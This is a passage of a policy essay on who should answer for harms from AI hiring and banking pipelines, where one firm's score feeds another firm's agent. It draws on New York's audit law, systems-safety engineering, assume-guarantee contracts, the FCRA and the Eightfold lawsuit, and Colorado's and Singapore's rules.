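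For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers and record what a job applicant would experience. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow reading, a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool qualifies and needn't publish their decision. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have decided that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply. Wright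 and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb. The tools may be that fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern. An employer that gets a bad result has an obvious reason to stop using the tool, or to decide that the law doesn't cover it. If that explains the pattern, the published audits are weak evidence about the tools that nobody reported on.

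The regulator did not fill the gap. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Complaints are a poor way to trigger enforcement here in any case, because applicants rarely know that a tool scored them, and employers may not have provided the notice that would tell them.

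A less obvious flaw is that the measure the city chose for scoring tools leaves out the employer's threshold, even though the city put the duty on the party that sets it. Auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, then divide each share by the highest one. Suppose groups A and B from the earlier threshold example are equally large. The median is then 57.5, about 60% of group A and 40% of group B score above it, and the audit reports a ratio of 0.67. The employers with thresholds of 50 and 70, whose actual ratios were 0.82 and 0.42, would both publish 0.67.

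For such tools, the audit is a component evaluation paid for by the wrong company, or at least by one with no special advantage in doing it. Employers also needed their vendors' cooperation. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, reported that auditors had trouble accessing data.

New York's experience is good evidence against letting the acting party decide whether it has a duty, and against relying on complaints for enforcement. It is weaker evidence about whether duties should fall on the acting party. A better test would require every employer that buys a scoring tool to declare it, and would measure pass rates at the threshold each employer uses.

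### Answering for what one cannot inspect

The main objection is that the acting party would answer for faults it can't see. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, warns that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems they did not design and have no real insight into. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, but they think placing the whole burden on any single party makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control.

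The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a failure absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which a relief valve stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators believed it was shut. They received much of the blame for the accident.

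In a hiring pipeline, the most likely crumple zone is a recruiter who must approve 300 rejections in an afternoon and sees only the scores. A duty on the employer doesn't automatically protect that recruiter, because the employer may try to meet it by adding an approval button and blaming whoever pressed it. Elish's idea fits the employer less well because, unlike an operator on shift, the employer chose the tool, profits from it, and could have bought another. But a small firm with a take-it-or-leave-it contract is closer to the operator's position than a large bank is.

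In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung studied a related group, companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's general-purpose model. These companies can make a model more capable or weaken its safety features, so rules that apply only to the original developer can fail. But the companies are numerous and varied, and their number is growing, so regulating them directly could be hard to enforce and could stifle innovation. The three expect that lawmakers will need to make upstream developers reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by restricting what customers can change. They think direct duties on downstream developers may also be justified where those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

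They didn't write their criterion for employers and banks, but it could be useful there too. An employer that sets its own threshold and lets an agent send rejections can make a mediocre score much more harmful. If the vendor has locked those settings, the employer can do little except stop using the product, so a demanding duty to test it would be harder to justify.

Defenders of duties on the acting party reply that buyers can demand information. If a bank needs test results to satisfy its supervisor, a vendor that refuses to provide them loses the sale. The duty would then reach the maker through the contract, without the regulator ever having to deal with it. This was roughly how SR 11-7 was meant to work. (Economists have modelled what happens when regulators target only the downstream firm, and the results aren't always so convenient.)

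The reply depends on bargaining power, and recent events in banking suggest that even banks often lack it. On 11 September 2026, regulators proposed more supervision of core service providers, the companies that run banks' basic account systems. The regulators said these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their due diligence, according to *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026). The same day, they proposed new guidance on third parties in general. *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that banks would stay liable for what their providers do in regulated banking activities. But a bank could accept that a vendor isn't permitted to share some requested information, if other factors compensate. The bank would then be liable for the vendor's work despite having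 less information than it wanted.

Buyers might do better if they vetted vendors together. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a plan for an independent organisation that would help certify whether vendors meet federal guidelines. The draft term sheet, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), would make the scheme voluntary. One certificate could spare hundreds of small banks from asking the same questions, but it would mostly cover the vendor and its product, and each bank would still have to check its own use.

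A large enough buyer can also learn from its own results, without the vendor's help. Suppose a hiring tool passes 50% of one group and 31% of another. At the usual 5% significance level, an employer with 40 applicants from each group would miss that gap more than half the time. An employer with 4,000 from each would almost never miss it. A duty to monitor outcomes therefore makes sense for a national retailer, but a dentist hiring a receptionist would learn almost nothing from it. Brown similarly argues that small businesses in AI supply chains may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk.

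The vendor can't disclose every fault, because some, like the rejections based on provisional scores, don't exist until someone connects the systems. The customer may see the effects first, and it can stop the agent while someone finds the cause.

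## The case for treating the whole pipeline as one system

People who want regulators to treat the pipeline as a single system, with one party answerable for it, can point to failures like the rejections based on provisional scores. The scoring firm and the agent firm could each have tested their own product for years without finding that fault.

### Safety as a property of the system

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," wrote Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, in a book quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014). In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson explains the idea with a valve. An inspector can measure the valve's reliability, which is the probability that it will meet its specification over a given time and under given conditions. But nobody can tell whether the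 valve is safe without knowing which plant it belongs to, because the same valve may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another.

One of her examples is an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control where it was. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, so the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The catalyst had just gone in, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air. Every part had worked as specified, so more reliable parts wouldn't have prevented the accident.

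The accuracy of a score, like the reliability of a valve, is a property of one component. The scoring firm can measure it alone, at least for a given pool of applicants. Whether the score is safe to act on also depends on the threshold, what the agent may do, and whether anyone can reopen a rejected application.

Leveson's method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure of control rather than as a chain of broken parts. An analyst starts with the losses to avoid and works back to the conditions that could lead to them. In the hiring pipeline, a qualified applicant could miss an interview because the agent closes a file while the score is still provisional. The analyst turns this into a constraint (the agent must never reject anyone on a provisional score) and asks who enforces it. The scoring firm might fail to mark its scores as provisional,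 the agent might ignore the mark, or the employer might have promised answers too quickly for anyone to wait for the final score. Any of these would break the constraint, and only the first is a matter for the scoring firm.

STAMP can be applied beyond machinery. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2016 edition), Leveson used it to analyze the recall of the painkiller Vioxx and the bacterial contamination of a Canadian town's water supply. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends STAMP for AI but calls it an open question whether the method will be as useful there. One reason for doubt is that "worked as specified" has a fairly definite meaning for a valve, whereas nobody can write down the right score for every CV in advance. This makes it harder to tell a faulty ranking model from a faulty combination of components.

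The passage from Leveson's book goes on to say that engineers must control safety at the level of the system, not the component. Taken literally, that would leave little room for component evaluations, but Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, leaves more room for them. Her example is a hospital laboratory. Bad analysis of a specimen can harm a patient, but the hardest errors to prevent arise when the laboratory communicates its results to the physician. She wants the hospital to control both kinds of error. A laboratory result is much like a score, so her argument supports testing the whole pipeline in addition to the scoring model.

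### What each company can see

Someone has to test the whole pipeline, but often nobody can see all of it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes chains of organisations that together produce, deploy and use an AI system, linked by the data that flows between them. One company's sensor might feed a second company's analytics service, which feeds a third company's decision system. Each company keeps control of its own part and sells access to it as a service, so its customers never receive a finished product they could take apart.

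Cobbe and her co-authors call the limit of a company's view its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may know nothing beyond that. Suppose the scoring firm in the hiring pipeline rents a language model to extract skills from CVs, and the model's developer buys labelled data from a contractor. The contractor is three steps from the employer, which wouldn't know that it exists. If the contractor starts labelling foreign degrees differently, some applicants' scores could fall.

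Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows enough about both the production and the use of a system to assess its risks reliably. This strongly supports examining the chain as a whole, but is weaker support for making a single party answer for it. They write that the companies are not equally responsible, and that none is responsible for the whole chain. They want to allocate accountability according to what each company does and controls.

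The people who build the parts may not look beyond them either. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI practitioners from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought dealing with it was someone else's job. One, who worked far upstream, compared the situation to selling pipe-making equipment to a customer who then makes gun barrels. Another, who built machine translation demos from existing components, didn't take full responsibility for the framework because others had built it. He also didn't expect anyone to check his output for bias, and believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead who sold virtual-reality services to defence clients was relieved that programme managers stood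 between him and the users.

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing what is inside. This lets people build systems too large for anyone to understand fully, but it also "fractures the knowledge" people would need to feel responsible, according to a research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

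Twenty-seven interviews can't establish how common these attitudes are, especially since the researchers found some participants through their own contacts. But they suggest that conscientious engineers could still leave a fault at the handover unfixed. The translation engineer seems to have sincerely expected the next engineer in the chain to know about bias. Widder and Nafus criticise ethics guidelines for assuming that someone has complete knowledge and control. Their remedy would instead build on the relationships that companies already have with their neighbours in the chain.

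### How a remark becomes a formal report

Neumann and Singh call it a "cascade" when components alter what other components receive, so that their effects accumulate. Their workplace chatbot turns an employee's remark about feeling overwhelmed into a formal report, though each step looks reasonable on its own. A database supplies recent messages, as designed, and an outside vendor's classifier analyses the remark in that context. The classifier's crisis result triggers an intervention plan, and a general-purpose model receives the plan and writes a therapeutic reply to someone in crisis.

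Suppose the vendor had tested its classifier on single sentences, and the classifier had correctly ignored "I'm feeling overwhelmed". That result would be accurate, but it wouldn't cover the input that the database creates. The model that writes the reply could also pass its own test, because the reply suits the plan. An end-to-end evaluation with a mildly stressed employee would reveal the false alarm.

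Neumann and Singh would analyse the chain in two ways, by component and by the company that controls each component. The second analysis shows who could have prevented the report. Whoever runs the database could retrieve fewer messages, the vendor could require clearer signs of danger before its classifier flags a crisis, and the employer could have a person read the conversation before anyone files a report. Any one of these changes might be enough, so a company isn't necessarily the one at fault just because it could have prevented the harm.

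The chatbot is an illustration, and Neumann and Singh offer no estimate of how often cascades cause harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes a similar argument about the most capable general-purpose models, which run alongside input filters, output monitors, identity checks and other safeguards. It, too, calls it only "conceivable" that these processes interact in ways that separate analyses would miss. The chemical plant is better evidence that such failures happen, but its computer was far simpler.

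### What researchers measure and audit

Researchers have mostly measured parts of AI systems rather than whole systems. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of fairness, privacy, transparency and other ethical qualities from 257 academic articles. Of these, 453 (57.3%) assess the model and 337 (42.6%) its output, with some measures counted under both. Only about 3% assess the full system, and 15 of those concern sustainability, such as total energy use, which leaves perhaps ten that measure a full system's other effects.

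Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which anyone had traced a component's measurement to a harm that users later experienced. Component measures could still predict harm, since the researchers may not have looked for a connection. But a regulator who relies on such measures is assuming a connection that this literature hasn't established. The database searches ended in August 2023, so the collection provides little evidence about agents.

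In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for work on integration audits. They kept 58 that examined how an AI system's parts work together, or how the system works with its surroundings or with other systems. They sorted the audits by the place where these things join, which they call an integration site.

| Integration site | Example from the review | Counterpart in the hiring pipeline |
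|---|---|---|
| Between components of one system | Whether sending health records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors | Whether the scoring model misses skills when a CV has an unusual layout |
| Between a system and its environment | How physicians use an AI's recommendations when they prioritise patients | Whether recruiters ever overturn a rejection |
| Between two or more AI systems | How a language model's summaries of patient records feed a second model that predicts risk | Whether the agent treats a provisional score as final |

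Of the 58 documents, 65.5% only conceptualised or proposed an audit, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Some confused auditing a system with auditing a model. One, for example, claimed to audit systems that classify melanoma but reported only the models' accuracy.

Audits that span two AI systems are the kind that matters most when one model scores and an agent acts, but they were also the least developed. They usually separated the risks of the upstream model from those of its downstream use. Davis and colleagues rarely found a model's provider and the company that integrated it working together to trace the whole chain.

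Aviation has had integration audits since the 1960s. Its certification rules require independent auditors, a systematic process that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the fault, so a fault in the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. The AI audits in the review met the last condition, which was a criterion for including them, but mostly failed the other two. (Even aviation's rules didn't prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people and which Davis and her co-authors attribute largely to failures of integration.)

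These findings suggest that regulators have good reason to ask for integration audits but would struggle to say what a company must do to pass one. A law that simply required companies to "audit the pipeline" could end up like New York's, with published audits that reveal little about how employers use the tools.

### An audit in three layers

Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, propose auditing the organisation that provides a language model, the model itself, and the applications people build on it. The governance audit examines the provider's processes, such as how it manages risks and decides who gets access. The model audit examines performance before anyone adapts the model to a particular use, and the application audit examines performance in that use. The three audits provide effective assurance only if auditors coordinate them.

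In the hiring pipeline, coordination would mean that each auditor uses the others' findings. The model auditor might find that the ranking model is unreliable for people with long career breaks. The application auditor would then include such applicants in the end-to-end evaluation and check whether the agent rejects them without review. If it does, the application auditor would report this to the scoring firm, and the governance auditor would later check what the firm did about it and whether it warned its other customers. Without this exchange, three separate audit certificates would not help the employer judge whether the pipeline works.

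The plan is easiest to follow when an application uses one main model. The hiring pipeline has two models, the ranking model and the general-purpose model under the agent, and three suppliers. A full set of audits would be two model audits, three governance audits and an application audit. A large employer might manage that, but a small one wouldn't, so auditors would have to reuse the suppliers' audits across many customers. Only the application audit has to be new for each customer, and it is the one that would catch the provisional-score problem.

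### Who would own the whole

An aircraft manufacturer chooses the parts and has to show that they work together. A hiring pipeline may have no equivalent, and Cobbe and her co-authors observe that typically no one company has overall control of an AI supply chain. Without such a company, a duty to test the whole pipeline might fall on nobody.

The law could name an owner, and the obvious candidate is whoever assembles the pipeline. In the hiring example that is the employer, who bought two products and connected them. If the agent firm had instead sold a package with the ranking model already inside, it would be the agent firm. This is the practical difference from a rule that always puts the main duties on the party that acts. (The European Commission has a single-system rule of its own under the AI Act.)

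But naming an owner for the pipeline doesn't give that owner access to its parts. Only about a quarter of the documents that Davis and her co-authors reviewed discussed involving outside vendors. In one audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics, the auditors examined a single product because they couldn't get access to the other tools. The review contrasts this with medical devices, where an international audit programme gives regulators full access to the systems they examine. A duty to answer for the whole pipeline would need a similar right of access, because a small employer can't negotiate access to a vendor's test environment. Without one, the owner would be in much the same position as the bank that is liable for a vendor's model it can't inspect.

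### Pipelines that change as they run

An end-to-end evaluation also depends on the pipeline staying the same after the auditor tests it. Cobbe and her co-authors point out that a chain can differ each time it runs. A service that detects a face in a video may call another to identify the person, and the result may determine whether a third raises an alert. The full structure may become clear only after the outcome. Agents make this worse because they may look for tools while they work and choose different ones for each task, as Neumann and Singh note. The hiring agent could pass its audit in March and start using a new CV-checking service in April without anyone deciding that it should.

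The number of possible pipelines is a problem even when the parts are fixed. Ten settings that can each be on or off give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, before anyone changes a threshold or updates a model. Testers need far fewer tests if they only cover every *pair* of settings. Six well-chosen tests can include all four on/off combinations for each of the 45 pairs. At least one of them would have both provisional scores and one-hour answers switched on, and would catch that fault if the test applicants included someone whose papers arrive late. But six tests can't cover all eight combinations of any *three* settings, so a fault that needs three particular settings at once could go undetected. The false crisis report would be such a fault if it depends on message retrieval, the classifier and automatic reporting.

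A better response to both problems is to control the dangerous action instead of trying to test every route to it. Leveson gives the example of hospital tubes that carry medication, oxygen and food. A hospital can train its staff to connect them correctly, but it is safer to buy tubes that don't fit the wrong connector. Similarly, the employer could make its email system block any rejection unless the applicant's score is marked as final. This check works whatever tools and route the agent uses, as long as the agent can't send the email some other way or change the mark. An auditor can test it directly, for instance by telling the agent to reject someone with a provisional score.

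This only works for dangers that somebody has thought of and software can recognise. A program can check whether a score is final, but not whether it is fair. For the rest, the owner has to watch the pipeline in use and repeat the evaluation when a supplier changes something important, which depends on the supplier telling the owner about the change.

### When the whole fails

An end-to-end evaluation can show that a pipeline rejects too many qualified applicants, but not why. By Leveson's reasoning, looking for a single cause may be a mistake. In 1995, the crew of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot entered "R" in the flight computer, which stood for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that would each account for the accident, including the pilot's failure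 to check the new course, the airline's training, the design of the computer, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. She argues that which one someone chooses may depend more on the person than on the accident.

A list of seven causes is better than a list of one for preventing the next crash, because it offers seven things to fix. It is less helpful to an employer who needs to know which supplier to call, or to a court that must decide who pays. Both need ways to find the cause of a failure, usually logs and tests of the separate parts.

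Testing the parts separately can also matter when the whole pipeline passes. Suppose the ranking model scores one group of applicants five points too low. The agent firm notices that too few of them get interviews and quietly adds five points to their scores. The final results look fair, so an end-to-end evaluation finds nothing wrong. Then the scoring firm finds and corrects its error. The agent still adds five points, so the pipeline now favours that group, and the scoring firm appears to have caused the problem even though its model has improved.

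## The case for dividing duties at the handover

The agent firm could have told the scoring firm that it was adding five points, and the scoring firm could have warned the agent firm before it changed the model. People who want to divide duties at the handover would require both disclosures. Each firm would be responsible for what it controls and for giving the other firm the information it needs.

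### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers have a precise version of this idea called an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee whenever that assumption holds. The contract is a technical specification, but two firms could copy its terms into a legal one. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) developed such contracts for the computers inside machines, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies them to agents built on language models. In one of its examples, an agent pays refunds on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent never refunds more than the authorised limit. If the service sends the wrong limit and the agent obeys it, the agent has not breached the contract.

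Suppose the scoring model has the contract (*A*₁, *G*₁) and the acting agent has (*A*₂, *G*₂). *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard rule for joining them:

*G* = *G*₁ and *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ and *A*₂) or not (*G*₁ and *G*₂)

Each guarantee here is conditional on the component's own assumption, so a component can't break its guarantee once that assumption has failed. The second half of *A* removes requirements that one component already meets for the other. Suppose the agent assumes that every score it receives is final, and the scoring model guarantees to send only final scores. A provisional score could then reach the agent only if the scoring model had broken its guarantee or the scoring model's assumption had failed. The employer therefore only has to satisfy the scoring model's assumption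 and doesn't have to guard against provisional scores separately.

In the case of the late certificates, the scoring firm promised a good score within a day and sent provisional scores in the meantime. That promise doesn't satisfy the agent's assumption that every score is final, so the assumption stays in *A* and becomes the employer's responsibility. Combining the two contracts on paper would have revealed the mismatch before anyone connected the software, provided the agent firm had written its assumption down.

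Someone also has to check that the agent doesn't undermine the scoring model that feeds it. If that model assumes that each applicant's CV arrives once and unedited, an agent that reformats and resubmits a CV breaks that assumption.

Two further operations, refinement and quotient, are useful to a buyer. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and promises no less, and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes refinement as a test of whether one component can substitute for another. A more accurate version of the ranking model can still fail this test, for example if it needs every applicant's exam grades and the old version didn't. *Pacti* (2023) uses the quotient to work out what a missing component must do. An employer that knows what it owes applicants and has the scoring firm's terms can derive what to demand from an agent firm before choosing one.

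### Parts built before their vehicle

Car manufacturers buy many parts from suppliers who designed them without knowing which vehicle they would go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". A supplier of a steering chip, for example, might assume that the steering system will shut off the motor within 50 milliseconds of an error signal. It designs and tests the chip on that basis and documents the assumption. The company that installs the chip must check whether the assumption is true of its vehicle. If the shutoff takes 80 milliseconds, somebody has to change the chip or the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

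The same procedure seems to suit a ranking model, whose maker also doesn't know where it will be used, but the assumptions are harder to check. An engineer can measure the steering assumption, which is one number, while "these applicants resemble the ones we tested" is a judgement about thousands of people. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended that the standard set different safety requirements for machine learning depending on whether anyone can specify what the software should do. It also recommended allowing machine learning only inside individual components, because most system safety techniques don't work on a single end-to-end model. That advice favours a pipeline with a visible handover over one large model that reads CVs and sends rejections.

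### A contract for the hiring pipeline

A scoring firm can't promise the right score for every CV, so it has to promise error rates instead. A short contract for the hiring pipeline might look like this.

| Term | Scoring firm | Employer and agent firm |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant population | Has tested the model on CVs in English for office jobs, and returns "unable to score" for anything else | Send only such applications for scoring, and pass unscored ones to a recruiter |
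| Permitted threshold | Publishes pass rates by group for thresholds from 40 to 50 | Keep the threshold in that range and stop the agent from changing it |
| Error rate | At most 10% of qualified applicants score below the threshold | At most 1% of the agent's emails contradict the score |
| Provisional scores | Marks every score as provisional or final | Reject nobody on a provisional score |
| Updates | Gives 30 days' notice and keeps the old version running meanwhile | Repeat the end-to-end evaluation before switching |
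| Logs | Records the input, score and model version | Record the threshold, instructions and email under the same identifier |

The threshold row allows only cut-offs at which group B's pass rate stayed above four-fifths of group A's, which rules out the earlier cut-off of 60. If an employer insists on 60, the scoring firm can refuse, improve the model, or show that scores at that level track ability to do the job. Each option requires someone to decide deliberately what might otherwise have happened by accident.

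The two error rates also need care. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 300 of them are qualified. The scoring firm's promise allows 30 qualified applicants to score too low. The agent firm's promise allows ten wrong emails, and all ten could go to qualified applicants who passed. The pipeline might therefore reject 40 of the 300, or 13.3%, although adding the two promised rates gives 11%. The percentages refer to different groups of people, and whoever joins the contracts has to notice. (A promise of calibration, under which 70% of applicants with a predicted 70% chance of success do succeed, raises similar problems.)

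The employer can't check the 10% promise from its normal records, because it never learns how good the rejected applicants were. It could check by interviewing a random sample regardless of score. If the sample included 300 qualified people, a true error rate of 15% would produce about 45 low scores instead of the promised 30 or fewer, a gap too large to attribute to chance. A small employer would again have too few applicants to detect the difference.

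The logs can help determine which firm broke the contract. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's record of tool calls against its contract and distinguishes a failed assumption from a broken guarantee. In the hiring pipeline, the scoring firm would be in breach if a provisional score arrived marked as final, and the agent firm would be in breach if it sent a rejection based on a score marked as provisional. But ContrAgent can only check conditions that are true or false of a particular run, and a single rejection cannot prove that an error rate is too high.

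### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

American law has divided duties over reports on people since 1970. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers "consumer reporting agencies", companies that assemble or evaluate information about consumers for others to use in decisions on credit, insurance or jobs. The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, filed in January 2026, sets out how the Act applies to hiring.

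An employer that wants a report must first tell the applicant in a separate document and get permission. The agency may release the report only after the employer certifies that it has done this, will follow the rules on notice and disputes, and won't use the report to discriminate illegally. The agency must take reasonable steps to verify who its customers are and why they want the report, and must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must send them a copy. If the applicant disputes an entry, the agency must investigate, correct any error and notify the employer.

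The certificate works like an assume-guarantee contract that the parties can't negotiate away. The FCRA also deals with a problem that OQ faced in the SCHUFA case, where the credit agency could correct its score but couldn't make the bank reconsider. Under the Act, the applicant sees the report while the job may still be open, and the employer learns of any correction. The employer may still reject the applicant, but only after the applicant has received the report.

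In a study reported to Congress in 2012, Federal Trade Commission researchers helped 1,001 consumers check their reports from the three national credit agencies for errors. About one in four found an error that might affect their credit score, and about one in five got an agency to correct something after a dispute. For about one in twenty, the corrections were large enough that they might have been paying more for a loan. The agencies had owed a duty of accuracy for four decades, so the duty alone clearly didn't produce accurate files. The right to dispute errors worked better, at least for people who had help using it. Most consumers don't have that help, and those who never check their files won't find the errors.

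### The Eightfold suit

Eightfold AI sells employers software that gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 for a particular job. The plaintiffs in the 2026 lawsuit, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, claim that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and ignored the duties of one. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through web pages hosted by Eightfold, and got no interview. According to the complaint, she received no separate notice that anyone would compile a report on her, no copy of the report and no chance to correct it. The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold never obtained the required certificates from employers.

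The plaintiffs don't need to prove that the scores were biased or wrong. That makes their case simpler than *Mobley v. Workday*, which depends on comparing outcomes across groups, but a victory wouldn't establish whether the scores are any good.

Eightfold denies the allegations. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarises a brief in which Eightfold calls itself a software company that neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on 4 August and had not ruled about a month later, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

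The source of the data matters to the dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce the Act, advised in 2024 that a company could count as a consumer reporting agency if its scores drew on data from sources other than the employer receiving them, such as public websites or the company's other customers. The Trump administration withdrew the advice in 2025, but the statute did not change. The plaintiffs say Eightfold takes data from LinkedIn, GitHub and elsewhere, while Eightfold says it uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide.

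If the court adopts a test like the Bureau's, a vendor that scores applicants using only the employer's own records might owe those applicants nothing under the FCRA, even though a low score would still lose them the interview. That test made sense when the main danger was a secret file of gossip. It is a poor way to decide who is responsible for a ranking model, because the harm depends more on what employers do with the score than on where the data came from.

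Even if the plaintiffs win, applicants may find it hard to dispute a prediction. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes the allegation that Eightfold's software labels some applicants "introvert" or "team player". A person can prove that a credit file lists somebody else's debt, but it's not obvious what evidence would correct a label like that, or a Match Score of 2.5. The applicant can correct the facts that went into the score, but checking whether the model weighs those facts sensibly takes a component evaluation, which the dispute procedure doesn't provide.

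### Colorado's developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), signed into law on 14 May 2026, divides duties specifically for automated decisions. It replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which never took effect, with rules that Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act covers technology whose output "materially influences" decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care or public services. It exempts fraud prevention and content moderation, so it probably covers neither a bank's fraud model nor the agent that blocks cards based on its scores.

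Developers must tell deployers about the technology's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and give them instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also announce material updates and keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years. Deployers must notify people that they use the technology. Within 30 days of a decision against someone, they must explain the decision and the technology's part in it, and tell the person how to find out which product and version the deployer used. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable", but the right of correction doesn't cover predictions or scores.

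Most of these terms would fit into the hiring contract above, but the Act contains no duty to test. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops the old one's annual impact assessments and general duty of care. A developer must disclose the limitations it knows about, so one that runs few tests has less to disclose.

The Act also requires developers to give information to deployers, but not to other developers. In the hiring pipeline, the scoring firm would tell the employer that some scores are provisional, and the agent firm would tell the employer that its agent answers within an hour. Both firms would have complied, but the employer would have to read the two documents together to notice the conflict, and these disclosure rules don't require it to do so.

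The agent firm might even argue that the Act doesn't cover its product. The exemptions include "communication of decisions" and workflow management, as long as they don't materially influence the outcome. An agent could plausibly qualify if it only emails rejections to people who score below a fixed threshold, but not if it lowers the threshold to fill its interview slots.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). xAI sued over the earlier law in April, and the federal Department of Justice joined on its side. Epstein Becker Green reports that the case is on hold and that xAI may seek an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The attorney general must adopt those rules by 1 January, and the public could comment on a draft until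 26 October. Violations carry penalties of up to $20,000 each, but only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so an applicant who never receives the required explanation can complain but can't sue under the Act.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026 and updated it on 20 May. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide for organisations that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Governance Framework for Agentic AI Launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts as assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly.

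The framework applies equally to organisations that build their own agents and those that buy them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether or not they follow the framework. A Singaporean employer could agree with its suppliers on who tests the agent and who keeps the logs, but it would still have its own legal duties. This approach is closer to placing the main duties on the party that acts, and advising it on how to manage them, than to the FCRA, which gives the scorer its own duties.

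### Buyers who can't negotiate

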